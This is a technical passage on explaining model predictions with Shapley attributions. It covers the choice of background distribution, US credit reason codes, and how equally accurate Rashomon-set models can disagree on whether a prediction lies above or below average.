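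Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, objects that a constructed point can lie where there is hardly any data. The percentiles don't account for how features vary together, so the point may combine values that no real person has. The baseline also depends on the model, which determines the signs of the weights and the final p.

### Similar cases with the opposite decision

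Albini and colleagues want explanations that help people overturn a refusal. Their background consists of counterfactual inputs, which resemble the person's own but lead to the other decision. To find these in their experiments, they converted every feature to a percentile, added up the differences between the person and each training case, and kept the 100 nearest cases with the opposite decision.

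The attributions then explain why the model refused this person and accepted similar people. Someone with a new account and no mortgage can relate to other such customers more easily than to a population full of homeowners. The decision also determines the sign of the gap. All the references are on the other side of the threshold, so a refused applicant always scores worse than the references' average.

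Two people who were refused can have the same attribution for a feature even though one needs to raise its value and the other needs to lower it. Albini and colleagues therefore add a direction for each feature, up if the average of the 100 references is higher than the person's value and down if it is lower.

They compared this background with three others: the whole training set, the training cases with the opposite recorded outcome, and the training cases with the opposite prediction. They trained an ensemble of decision trees on each of three datasets (home equity credit lines, Lending Club loans and wine quality) and took up to 4,000 rejected cases from each. They then simulated a person who reads the explanation, moves only the top few features that counted against them, each in the suggested direction, and divides the effort among those features at random. They measured the total change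 in percentiles needed to reverse the decision.

On all three datasets, the 100 nearest cases led to the easier reversal more often than each alternative did. This advantage tended to grow as the simulated person could change more features, and it held under other assumptions about how much effort changes take and how people divide their effort. The best number of neighbours varied between 10 and 100, depending on the dataset.

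Some of the improvement may come from better directions rather than from the background. The explanations from nearest cases used directions tailored to each person, while the other three used one direction per feature for everyone, based on its correlation with the outcome in the training data. Giving all four backgrounds the personal directions would separate the two effects.

Albini and colleagues also concede that nobody knows how real people would act on such explanations. Their measure assumes that someone can change one feature without affecting the others, which is doubtful for income and debt.

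Hentschel objects that realistic counterfactuals are hard to generate when there are many features. That applies to methods that invent new inputs, but not to the version Albini and colleagues tested, which uses only real training cases as references. He also objects that the background changes from person to person, which is true of both. Two refused applicants with different attributions may differ in their own circumstances or only in their neighbours, so a lender can't compare their explanations directly. The background also depends on the model, more than any other background in this section does.

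### Real cases with near-average predictions

Hentschel proposes still explaining why a prediction differs from the average, but using a background of only real cases whose predictions are close to that average. When the background is the whole sample, the average comes from combining people whose predictions are far above it with people whose predictions are far below it.

Write m for the model's average prediction and z₁, z₂ and so on for the cases in the data. A kernel K, a function that is largest at zero and falls off on both sides, converts each case's distance from m into a weight:

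weight of z_i = K((h(z_i) − m) / b) ÷ sum over all j of K((h(z_j) − m) / b)

A common choice is the bell curve K(r) = exp(−r²/2). The bandwidth b determines how close to the average a prediction must be to receive substantial weight. With more data, b can be smaller, provided that the number of cases receiving substantial weight keeps growing.

Existing SHAP software requires references with equal weights, so Hentschel uses an approximation. He takes a fixed number of cases, say 100, whose predictions are nearest to m. If their mean prediction differs from m, he shifts the selection toward lower or higher predictions until the mean is as close to m as possible.

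His regression example uses the model

h(x) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂

where both features are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average prediction is 2. The input with average features, (0, 0), has a prediction of only 1, because squaring gives extra weight to values of x₁ far from 1. The model is additive, so the attributions are simple:

φ₁ = (x₁ − 1)² − average of (z₁ − 1)² over the background

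φ₂ = x₂ − average of z₂ over the background

Hentschel explained a large number of simulated inputs against each background and averaged the attributions:

| Background | Average prediction | Mean φ₁ | Mean φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input with average features | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| One constructed neutral point | 2.00 | 1.68 | −1.62 |
| Random sample of 100 | 2.17 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| 101 real cases near the average | 2.00 | 0.62 | −0.56 |

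The prediction for the input with average features differs from the average prediction by one unit, and the constructed point's prediction matches the average only because its x₂ is unusually high. The random sample is off by 0.17 by chance. The near-average cases match the average prediction almost perfectly, and they gave nearly the same attributions as references simulated from the true distribution, which are available only in an artificial example.

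The means in the bottom row are not zero because most people's squared term is below its average of 2, which a few very large values pull up. Someone with a typical squared term reaches a prediction of 2 only with a higher x₂, so the near-average cases have an average x₂ of about 0.56 and an average squared term of about 1.44. The input (0, 0) has a prediction 1 below the average. Against the whole population, φ₁ is 1 − 2 = −1 and φ₂ is 0. Against near-average cases, φ₁ is 1 − 1.44 = −0.44 and φ₂ is −0.56, so x₂ gets the larger share of the shortfall even though it is exactly at its population average.

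Hentschel regards this as information that is lost when averaging over the whole sample. It correctly answers how someone differs from people with average predictions. But a reader told "below average because of x₂" will probably think x₂ is low for the population, which it isn't. The gap is −1 in both cases, so it can't be used to detect this misreading.

The two backgrounds sometimes give the same attributions. If the bank's applicants have independent, normally distributed incomes and debts, those who score near 0 average 0 in both income and debt, so the applicant's attributions remain +1.0 and −0.9. Hentschel's rule changes the explanation when the model is curved or has interactions, or when the data are lopsided.

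Hentschel also emphasises that his background involves no random draw. In the regression example, the average attributions varied between random samples by about 13% of their typical size. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, two explanations based on different samples of 100 images shared about 92% of their ten most important pixels. Selecting near-average cases eliminates this variation, but so does using the whole training set when there is enough computing power. Hentschel acknowledges that the variation returns if one retrains the model or collects new data.

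There may be few cases to select. For example, a confident classifier might give nearly everyone a probability close to 0 or 1, so that hardly anyone has the average prediction. Hentschel suggests widening the window and reporting how far its mean is from the target. Even then, the composite inputs created by replacement may not be realistic or near the average, which he treats as a separate issue.

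The same construction works at other levels of prediction. If it is centred on a pass mark, the background consists of real people who barely passed or barely failed, which gives the comparison Izzo and colleagues wanted without inventing a person. The background always depends on the model, because cases are chosen by their predictions.

### A range instead of a single choice

Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, specify a region of plausible populations instead of a single background, and compute the lowest and highest attribution each feature can receive within it. Data or prior knowledge fixes the region. This approach suits someone who knows which population they want to compare with but not its exact distribution.

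Their method covers yes-or-no features that are independent of one another. A population is then just a list of probabilities, one for each feature, and a region sets a lower and an upper limit for each probability. Their example is a classifier with three features, x, y and z, that accepts a case (output 1) if at most one of them is "yes" and otherwise rejects it (output 0). For a case with three "no" answers, the attribution to z is

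φ_z = (1/6) × p_z × (3p_x + 3p_y − 4p_x p_y)

where p_x, p_y and p_z are the shares of the population with a "yes" on each feature. If p_x and p_y are both ½ and p_z is ¾, z has an attribution of 0.25, and x and y have 0.19 each. If p_z is only ¼, z has 0.08, and the others have about 0.15. A "no" on z counts for more when fewer people share it, so the most important feature becomes the least important.

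The formula contains no squares or higher powers of any probability, so the attribution changes linearly as one probability varies and the others stay fixed. Because a linear function reaches its extremes at the ends of its range, the extremes over the whole region occur at its corners, where every probability is at one of its limits. For example, if p_x lies between ⅓ and ½, p_y is 1, and p_z lies between ⅓ and ⅔, checking the corners shows that φ_z ranges from 5/36 to 8/27, or about 0.14 to 0.30.

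The number of corners doubles with each uncertain feature. Cifuentes and colleagues proved that deciding whether an attribution can exceed a given value is NP-complete, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. This holds even for decision trees, although their attributions can be computed quickly for a single population of this kind. Deciding whether an attribution can be positive in one plausible population and negative in another is equally hard.

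With eight features there are only 256 corners, few enough to check them all. Cifuentes and colleagues did this for a decision tree trained on California housing data, after reducing each feature to two values. They estimated the probabilities from samples of various sizes and set the limits by how much the estimates varied across repeated samples. For one housing block, with samples of 0.4% of the data, median income and closeness to the ocean were the top two features throughout the region. Income ranked first in 4 of the 256 corners, and closeness to the ocean ranked first in the rest. With samples of 6.4%, closeness to the ocean always ranked first.

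Other rankings were less stable. At 6.4%, the top three still depended on the population in 4 of the 20 blocks, and even at 12.8%, the full ranking did in 10. Reducing each feature to two values and assuming that features are independent probably both affect these numbers. The independence assumption is plainly false for features such as latitude and longitude. Cifuentes and colleagues call their work a first step and suggest adding known dependencies between features.

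The bank also can't use a range to choose between different questions. The regions in this experiment allow for error in estimating one population, but the bank has to choose between using all applicants and using only those near the pass mark. It could draw a region wide enough to include both, but the ranges might then be too wide to be informative. Where a range is narrow, the bank can state the attribution without defending an exact background.

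### Which backgrounds depend on the model

| Background | Depends on the model | Depends on the explained input |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training sample | No | No |
| Cases with a given recorded outcome | No | No |
| People of similar age and sex | No | Yes |
| Cases that the model accepts | Yes | No |
| Neutral baseline on the decision boundary | Yes | No |
| 100 nearest cases with the opposite decision | Yes | Yes |
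| Real cases with near-average predictions | Yes | No |
| Region of plausible populations | No | No |

A reference group can change with the model. In the earlier example, Hentschel's rule would include the person with an income of 1.8 and a debt of 2.0, whose score of 0 is exactly average. If the weights were 0.9 and −1.0 instead of 1.0 and −0.9, the person's score would be 1.62 − 2.0 = −0.38, and they might well drop out. A fixed background would keep them under both formulas, but each model would still have its own average prediction over the same people.

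### Reasons for refusal under US credit law

In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It requires a lender that refuses an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons when the lender uses a credit score. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One averages over all applicants, and the other over applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score.

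Both methods are in the current text. The CFPB amended the regulation in 2026, but the changes listed in the summary of the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes. They took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

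The two methods can produce entirely different reasons. Imagine a scorecard with four factors and a pass mark of 60, and an applicant with 54 points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 26 | 6 | 19 | −1 |
| Debt | 12 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Length of credit history | 8 | 9 | 1 | 13 | 5 |
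| Income | 14 | 13 | −1 | 17 | 3 |
| Total | 54 | 69 | 15 | 61 | 7 |

People who barely pass on this scorecard tend to have heavy debts and patchy payment records, but make up for them with long credit histories and good incomes. If the lender states an applicant's two largest shortfalls, these will be debt and payment record when the comparison is with all applicants, but length of credit history and income when it is with those just above the pass mark. The commentary allows both methods.

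The scorecard only adds up points, so each shortfall is a Shapley attribution with its sign reversed, and the two methods amount to using two different backgrounds. An advantage of using applicants just above the pass mark is that a refused applicant must fall short of their average on at least one factor, because their average total is at least the pass mark. With a selective lender, a refused applicant can still be above the average of all applicants, as the woman with a score of 0.1 is, and might even be above it on every factor, which would leave no factor to give as a reason.

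All applicants are a larger and better defined group than those slightly above the passing score. The commentary doesn't specify how far "slightly above" extends, and a narrow band may contain few people.

Lenders may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one. A model with interactions has no separate points for each factor, so Shapley attributions against one of the two groups are a natural extension. The commentary gives no measure of similarity for judging them, but it requires the reasons to relate only to factors the system actually scored. This requirement is a reason not to use conditioning, which can attribute part of the gap to a feature the model does not use.

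The choice of group also matters when a lender replaces its scorecard with another that predicts defaults equally well. The group of all applicants stays the same, but different people may now be just above the pass mark. If an applicant refused under both scorecards is compared with the people just above the mark, her reasons could change partly because her own points have changed and partly because the comparison group has changed.

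## When equally accurate models disagree on the sign of the gap

Suppose the bank estimated its weights by least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest mean squared error on past borrowers' repayment records, and got 1.0 for income and −0.9 for debt. Weights of 0.9 and −1.0 fit the records almost as well, but they give the applicant a score of −0.1 instead of +0.1. The average applicant scores 0 under both formulas, so this applicant is above average under the first and below average under the second.

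### Why many models fit the same data

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect" into modelling in 2001. It comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give contradictory but equally plausible accounts of a crime. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, defines the Rashomon set as all models of a given class whose error is within a tolerance of the smallest achievable error. Write L(h) for the error of model h on the data, h* for the best-fitting model, and τ for the excess tolerance. A model h belongs to the set if

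L(h) ≤ L(h*) + τ

Parikh gives several reasons for the size of this set. When data are scarce and noisy, a worse model can match a better one by luck, though collecting more data reduces this problem. More data of the same kind don't help if an important variable was never recorded, because models that make different assumptions about it can still fit equally well. Training also adds variation, since many algorithms start from random values and stop before they reach the best solution. The set can be large even for simple models. Parikh cites a count of over 1,000 small decision trees that perform within 1% of the best on the COMPAS data.

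The set depends on the class of models considered. If all good linear models put an applicant above the average, a good neural network might still put her below it. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers on the subject and found that most definitions fix the model class and the prepared dataset. They consider this too narrow, because developers also choose how to clean the data, which features to keep and how to measure performance.

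### A test for agreement on the sign

One pair of models with gaps of opposite sign is enough to prove disagreement. Proving agreement is harder, because the set usually contains infinitely many models. Laberge and colleagues solve this by looking for the extremes:

- The models agree that the gap is positive if the smallest gap over the Rashomon set is above zero.
- They agree that it is negative if the largest gap over the set is below zero.

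Otherwise the sign is in dispute, and Laberge and colleagues abstain from explaining the prediction.

A common shortcut is to train a few models and compare them. In his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Additive Explanations of Machine Learning Models through Increased Alignment*, Laberge (2024) trained five neural networks on 1,000 simulated data points and dropped one whose test error was significantly worse. For one input, the other four predicted between 9.05 and 10.05, while their average predictions over the training data were all between −1.07 and −1.00. All four gaps were at least 10, so the networks agreed on the contrastive question (why the prediction is above average) even though their attributions differed.

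Agreement among four networks is fairly convincing when the gaps are that large. If the gap were close to zero, all four might fall on the same side by chance or because the training method favours similar solutions. Searching for the extremes also covers models nobody has trained, but it is feasible only for some classes of models.

### The range of the gap in a linear model

Least-squares linear models allow an exact answer. The errors of the best-fitting model are uncorrelated with every feature, so any other linear model's extra error is simply the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions:

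L(h) − L(h*) = average of (h(z) − h*(z))², with z drawn from the training data

An excess tolerance of 0.04 therefore includes every linear model whose scores differ from the best model's by at most √0.04 = 0.2 in root mean square. If the bank's best formula has a mean squared error of 0.8, this tolerance lets the error rise by 5%, which Laberge describes as a typical choice.

Assume that income and debt are uncorrelated in the bank's records. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a formula with weights w₁ and w₂ belongs to the Rashomon set if

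(w₁ − 1.0)² + (w₂ + 0.9)² ≤ 0.04

The weights of the equally accurate models form a disc of radius 0.2 around the best weights, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.9. The applicant's income and debt are both +1, so her gap is w₁ + w₂, which is 0.1 at the best weights. Lowering both weights equally to the edge of the disc, by 0.2/√2 = 0.141 each, gives the lowest gap, 0.859 − 1.041 = −0.18. Raising both by 0.141 gives the highest, 0.38. The models therefore disagree on the sign of her gap. A constant term in the formula would not change the gap, because it would shift her score and the average by the same amount.

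When features are correlated, the disc stretches into an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two weights. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights and includes least squares as a special case. The smallest and largest gaps over the ellipsoid are

best-fit gap ± √τ × √(aᵀA⁻¹a)

Here a is the comparison vector, which contains the model's inputs for x minus their averages over the background. The matrix A contains the average product of each pair of inputs over the training data. The second square root is a norm, which measures the length of a, and it is large when a points in a direction in which the training data vary little. The training data provide little information about how predictions change in such directions, so the weights can differ more among equally accurate models.

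For a linear model with a constant term and the training mean as the reference, this norm is the Mahalanobis distance of x from the mean:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the features. The Mahalanobis distance counts how many standard deviations a case is from the mean, taking account of correlations. With uncorrelated features of unit variance it is the ordinary distance, which for the applicant is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. Her range is therefore 0.1 ± 0.2 × 1.41, as before.

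The correlation between income and debt can make the range of her gap much wider or narrower. If it were 0.9, people with high incomes would usually have high debts too, and she would be a fairly ordinary applicant. Her distance would be 1.03 and her gap would range from −0.11 to 0.31. If the correlation were −0.9, hardly anyone would resemble her. Her distance would be 4.47 and her gap would range from −0.79 to 0.99.

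The sign of a person's gap is in dispute when the size of the best-fit gap is no more than √τ × D(x). Moving someone twice as far from the mean in the same direction doubles both sides, so the sign can be in dispute even for people who are far from the average and whose gaps are not especially small. It depends on how far a person's strengths and weaknesses cancel out, relative to how unusual the person is. For example, an applicant with an income and a debt of +3 has a best-fit gap of 0.3, three times the first applicant's, but her gap ranges from −0.55 to 1.15 across equally accurate models.

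If income and debt are independent and normally distributed, a tolerance of 0.04 leaves about 9.5% of applicants with a gap of uncertain sign. If there were ten such features instead of two, with the same tolerance and overall spread of scores, the share would be about 34%, because each extra feature adds another weight that can vary without much loss of accuracy.

### How much tolerance to allow

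The applicant's gap is positive in every model as long as the excess tolerance is below (0.1/1.41)² = 0.005. The models therefore begin to disagree on its sign after a fairly small increase in the mean squared error the bank accepts, from 0.8 to 0.805. The bank could calculate this critical tolerance, (gap/D)², for every applicant and report it instead of choosing one tolerance for everybody.

Where possible, Laberge prefers to choose the tolerance on statistical grounds, making the set large enough to contain, with high probability, the model of that class that would perform best on the whole population. If all the models in the set agree on the sign, this best model probably gives the same sign, even though nobody knows which model it is.

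Suppose the true relationship in the bank's data is linear, with normally distributed noise of variance 0.8. By standard regression theory, the tolerance must then be about 4.8 divided by the number of records for the set to contain the true weights with 95% probability. This gives 0.04 for 120 records and 0.005 for about 960. If the bank has several thousand records and the best weights are still 1.0 and −0.9, it can be confident that the applicant is above average under the true formula.

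A fixed allowance of 5% doesn't shrink this way. It may still be reasonable, because a bank might accept a slightly less accurate formula that is simpler or fairer, and that formula could put the applicant on the other side of the average. But the set then represents the formulas the bank would be willing to use, rather than uncertainty about the truth. Laberge acknowledges that researchers have not agreed on how small the allowance should be.

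### Additive models and house prices

The ellipsoid formula also works for additive models with curved effects. Such a model can transform each feature into several new inputs, such as pieces of a smooth curve, and weight them linearly. The comparison vector is then the transformed values for x minus their background averages, and the rest of the calculation is the same.

Laberge applied it to house sales data, with 1,460 training houses and 19 numerical features. The best-fitting model predicted the logarithm of the price with a typical error of 0.141 on the training data, and he allowed errors up to 0.1444. He chose this limit by simulating noise similar to the model's errors, so that the set of allowed models would have roughly a 95% chance of containing the best additive model. The limit allows a mean squared error about 0.001 higher than the best-fitting model's, so the predictions of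 any model in the set differ from that model's by at most about 3% of the price, in root mean square.

Even so, with the whole training set as the background, the models agreed on the sign of the gap for only 68% of the houses. For each of the other houses, one good model put it above the average and another put it below. These houses tended to have predictions close to the average. Every model put a house that sold for $40,000, the fifth-lowest price, below the average, with predictions ranging from $70,000 to $100,000.

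### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression makes predictions from similarities. The model has a list of reference cases r₁, r₂ and so on, and measures the similarity k between x and each of them. Its prediction is a weighted sum:

h(x) = α₁k(x, r₁) + α₂k(x, r₂) + …

These reference cases are part of the model and need not be the same as the background. Training chooses the weights α to keep the error small, with a penalty on functions that vary too sharply. Laberge includes this penalty in the definition of the Rashomon set, so a model with more error can be in the set if it is smooth enough.

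With squared error, this set is again an ellipsoid, with one dimension for each reference case. The gap is also linear in the weights. Each entry of the comparison vector is the similarity of x to one reference case minus the background's average similarity to that case. The same kind of formula therefore gives the smallest and largest gaps, even though the model can be a complicated curve in the original features.

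### Random forests and census incomes

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown with some randomness. Decision trees have no continuous weights to adjust, so Laberge's method varies which trees are in the forest. He trains a large pool of trees and considers every forest made from at least m of them.

The gap of a forest is the average of its trees' gaps. Suppose five trees have gaps of −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, so the full forest has a gap of 0.1. If a forest must have at least three of these trees, the smallest possible gap is the average of the three lowest, −0.1, and the largest is the average of the three highest, 0.3. Adding a fourth tree to either group moves its average closer to the full forest's gap.

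The remaining step is to choose m so that all these forests are accurate enough. For each test case, Laberge finds the worst prediction that any forest of at least m trees could make, and averages the errors. No single forest can have a higher average error, so he takes the smallest m that keeps this average within the tolerance.

He tested the method on 1994 census records of 48,842 people, predicting whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. He trained 1,000 trees and allowed a misclassification rate about 3 percentage points above that of the full forest, which gave m = 815. With 500 people from the training data as the background, the forests disagreed on the sign of the gap for 9.2% of individuals.

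This second figure is a minimum for the chosen tolerance, because the method leaves out some forests that are accurate enough. Many forests of fewer than 815 trees are probably accurate enough, but the method can't guarantee that all of them are. The 9.2% can't be compared directly with the 32% for houses, because the experiments used different models, measures of error and ways of choosing the tolerance. Together, the two results show that disputed signs are common enough to matter on real data.

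### Disagreement about the decision

Much of the research on Rashomon sets is about conflicting predictions, usually where two models classify the same person differently. About 35% of the papers that Ganesh and colleagues reviewed deal with this problem. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom one model rejects but an equally accurate model would approve, and who may therefore have grounds to question the decision.

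A decision depends on whether a prediction is above a cutoff, while the sign of the gap depends on whether it is above the model's average. Unless the cutoff happens to equal the average, the models can agree about one and disagree about the other. Suppose the bank keeps its pass mark of 0.38 but reduces the excess tolerance to 0.02. Its models then give these ranges for the applicant:

| Quantity | Range over the Rashomon set | Do the models agree? |
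|---|---|---|
| Gap | −0.10 to 0.30 | No |
| Decision at a pass mark of 0.38 | Refuse in every model | Yes |
| Attribution to income | 0.86 to 1.14 | Yes, positive |
| Attribution to debt | −1.04 to −0.76 | Yes, negative |

She is refused under every model, so she has no reason to blame the choice of model for the refusal. But some models place her score above the average and others place it below. With the original tolerance of 0.04, her highest possible score is 0.383, which is just high enough that the decision also depends on the model.

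The opposite case occurs in the census data. One person who earned more than $50,000 had predicted probabilities from 0.30 to 0.51 according to Laberge and colleagues, and from 0.30 to 0.50 according to the thesis. With a cutoff of 0.5, the first range includes forests that classify this person as earning more than $50,000 and forests that don't. But the average prediction over the background was 0.23, so the gap is positive for every forest. It therefore makes sense to ask why this person's prediction is above average, even though the classification depends on the forest.

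To check whether a linear model's decision is stable, one can use the same ellipsoid formula but replace the difference from the background with the person's own features. *ElliCE* (2026) does this for people who want to overturn a refusal. It calculates the lowest score that any model in an approximate Rashomon set would give the person after a proposed set of changes. If that score passes, the person would be accepted by every model in the set.

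Published rates of conflicting decisions don't measure how often models disagree on the sign of the gap. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measures ambiguity, the share of held-out cases for which models in the set make different predictions. Parikh cites a finding that more than 10% of individuals receive different classifications depending on the model. Neither measure uses an average over a background.

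*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that having many good models need not produce much disagreement if their predictions largely overlap, and that worst-case analysis can exaggerate the problem. The same caution applies to the sign test, which is also a worst-case analysis. It shows whether at least one model disagrees, but not how many do. In the loan example with a tolerance of 0.04, formulas that put the applicant below average occupy about 28% of the disc, so the disagreement doesn't come from a few extreme models, though for another applicant it might.

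### Disagreement about one feature

Even when all models agree on the sign of the gap, they may disagree on whether a particular feature raised or lowered the prediction. For the $40,000 house, every model predicted a below-average price, but the attributions to the garage's area and to the number of cars it holds varied in sign between models. These two features are highly correlated, so a model can rely more on one and less on the other with little loss of accuracy. When Laberge treated them as a single feature, every model agreed that the garage lowered the predicted price.

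A similar disagreement arose when Laberge explained why Robert Cannon's predicted COMPAS score was higher than James Rivelli's. In the best-fitting kernel model, being Black had a positive attribution. Another model in the Rashomon set gave race an attribution of zero, and its test error was not significantly worse. So the data could not establish that race contributed to the difference in predicted scores. Cannon's age, however, had a positive attribution in every model. Laberge warns that these models only imitate COMPAS, which uses many more features.

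*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows why such disputes are hard to avoid. If a model relies more on one of two features, and exchanging these features leaves the population unchanged, then a second model that uses each feature in place of the other is exactly as accurate, but the two attributions are swapped. If the person being explained has the same value for both features, the two models also make the same prediction for them, so the gap is identical and only the way it is divided among the features differs.

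Models can differ in this way even when their decisions always match. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines why models that agree on predictions still differ in their attributions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* counts how many of their most important features two models share when they assign a case to the same class. It warns that different attributions do not prove that two models work by different mechanisms.

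The applicant's case is the reverse. In every model in the table above, her income raises her score and her debt lowers it, and the sizes of these effects vary little. The models disagree only about which effect is larger. Checking the sign of each attribution would not reveal this disagreement, so the gap needs a separate test.

### Error in the background average

A gap can also have the wrong sign because the background is a small sample, even if the bank never changes its formula. Hwang and colleagues study the variation between repeated explanations of one fixed model, which they define as separate from the variation between models.

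Averaging over all the bank's records removes the sampling error but leaves the range from −0.18 to 0.38 unchanged, because the calculation of that range already uses the exact average. To narrow the range, the bank would need a stricter tolerance. Fitting the formula to more records might justify one.

A sampling error shifts everyone's gap in the same direction, but changing the model's weights can raise some people's gaps and lower others'. For example, going from weights of 1.0 and −0.9 to 0.9 and −1.0 lowers the applicant's gap from +0.1 to −0.1, but raises the gap from −0.1 to +0.1 for someone whose income and debt are both −1.

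Both kinds of error can occur together, as in the census experiment, which used a sample of 500 people as the background. For predictions between 0 and 1 that average 0.23, the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.23 × 0.77) = 0.42, so the average of 500 of them has a typical error of at most 0.019. The lowest prediction any forest gave for the person near the 0.5 cutoff was 0.30, 0.07 above the average. Another sample of 500 would almost certainly have left this person above average in every forest, but it could easily have changed the result for people whose predictions were within a few hundredths of 0.23.

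## Does sign disagreement leave the question without an answer?

When good models disagree on the sign of a gap, Laberge considers it "useless" to compute attributions from them, because the numbers would not answer the same contrastive question. For the loan applicant, the argument runs as follows:

1. A why-question presupposes that the fact it asks about is true.
2. "Why is her score above average?" therefore presupposes that her gap is positive.
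3. Some of the equally accurate formulas give her a positive gap, and others give her a negative one.
4. So nobody is entitled to assume that her gap is positive, or that it is negative.
5. So "why above average?" and "why below average?" are both ill-defined, and her case should go unexplained.

The first step is standard in the philosophy of explanation. Lipton states it for contrastive questions in *Making a Difference*. Anyone who asks why E happened rather than F presupposes that E happened and F did not. In one of his examples, someone asks why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis. A good answer cites a cause that made the difference, such as that only Smith had syphilis. If Jones turns out to have paresis too, the question has no answer, and the sensible reply is to correct it. The second step just applies the same point to gaps.

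According to an influential theory, a why-question arises in a conversation if what the participants already accept implies that the fact to be explained is true and its alternatives are false. The same question can therefore arise in one conversation and not in another, even when the facts are the same. In the applicant's case, what the participants accept depends on whether they are discussing the bank's own formula or all the formulas that fit its records.

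### A question about one formula

Step 3 moves from the applicant's score to the scores that other formulas would give her. The bank can check that its own formula puts her above average, so the question of why she scored above average does arise and has an answer. Other formulas would have scored her differently, but that doesn't change the score this one gave her. The US credit rules described earlier require reasons of this kind, since the reasons a lender gives must relate to factors that its system actually scored.

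An analyst might want to learn from the repayment records whether people like her are better risks than average, and why. More than one formula fits the records. With an excess tolerance of 0.04, the records are compatible with any gap from −0.18 to 0.38, so the analyst can't assume the gap is positive. Steps 3 and 4 are therefore sound for this question.

Laberge himself raises the objection that we shouldn't abstain from statements about the best-fitting model if that is the one that will be deployed. He replies that an explanation isn't trustworthy if a model with slightly more error contradicts it. That is a good reply if the explanation is meant to help us learn about borrowers. It is less convincing for someone who only wants to know how the bank's formula produced 0.1, because the attributions of +1.0 and −0.9 describe that exactly.

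Still, applicants may use an explanation to decide what to do next, and the bank may have replaced its formula by the time they reapply. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel warn in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* that explanations may have little value, or even do harm, unless users have some guarantee of how long a model will stay in use.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained between 20 and 100 neural networks on each of four datasets, varying only the random starting weights within each dataset. The networks they kept had nearly indistinguishable outputs but often very different attributions, even for cases the networks classified the same way. Müller and colleagues conclude that an explanation of one model can't serve as an explanation of another, however similarly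 they perform. A bank that retrains its formula every few months therefore has some of the analyst's reasons to care about the alternatives.

### What the formulas agree on

Even for the analyst, step 5 doesn't follow from step 4. As before, the applicant's income raised her score and her debt lowered it under every formula, and only which effect is larger varies. This still holds at a tolerance of 0.04, where the attributions range from 0.8 to 1.2 for income and from −1.1 to −0.7 for debt. Neither the claim about income nor the claim about debt presupposes a sign for the total. In this additive model, the foil for the income claim is the score she would have had with an average income, and the foil for the debt claim is the score she would have had with an average debt.

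Because the two attributions have opposite signs,

gap = φ_income + φ_debt = |φ_income| − |φ_debt|

The gap is therefore positive exactly when income has the larger attribution in absolute size. This means her prediction is above average exactly when her income mattered more than her debt.

The analyst can therefore also answer both original questions conditionally. If her score is above average, the reason is her income, and if it is below average, the reason is her debt. Both answers hold under every formula in the set. The analyst could also ask why her score is so close to average when her income is well above it. Every formula satisfies that question's presupposition, since her score is always within 0.38 of the average and scores have a standard deviation of about 1.35. The answer is that her debt offsets at least 66% of the effect of her income under every formula.

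With more than two features, models can agree on even more and still disagree on the sign of the gap. Take two equally accurate models that use income, savings and debt:

| Model | Income | Savings | Debt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.50 | +0.40 | −0.85 | +0.05 |
| Second | +0.50 | +0.40 | −0.95 | −0.05 |

Both models have the same signs and the same order of importance, with debt first, then income, then savings. But income and savings together outweigh debt only in the first model.

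A gap can have a disputed sign only if some features have attributions of opposite signs or at least one feature's attribution has a disputed sign. If neither is true, all nonzero attributions share one sign, and that sign is the same in every model. The attributions add up to the gap, so the gap has that sign in every model too.

Features can pull in opposite directions even when every formula puts the prediction on the same side of the average. For example, if an applicant's income is far above average and her debt is only slightly above average, her income raises the prediction and her debt lowers it, but every formula still puts her above average.

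When the sign of a gap is disputed because features with settled signs nearly cancel, abstention discards statements about those features that every good model supports. There may be little to discard if the dispute arises because the main feature's own sign is disputed. The share of cases with disputed gaps doesn't distinguish between these two conditions, so it doesn't measure how much abstention discards.

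In the loan example, all the disputes come from cancellation. Brunet and colleagues point out that in a linear model with centred features, a feature's attribution can change sign only if its weight does. None of the bank's weights reaches zero in the Rashomon set, so the formulas agree on the direction of both effects for every applicant, including the 9.5% whose gaps have a disputed sign.

### Keeping only the statements that every model supports

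Laberge and colleagues already have a method for keeping what the models agree on, but they apply it only after a case has passed the gap test:

1. Check the sign of the gap. If it is in dispute, abstain from the whole case.
2. Keep the features whose attributions have the same sign in every model.
3. For each pair of these features, state that one is at least as important as the other only if its attribution is at least as large in absolute size in every model.

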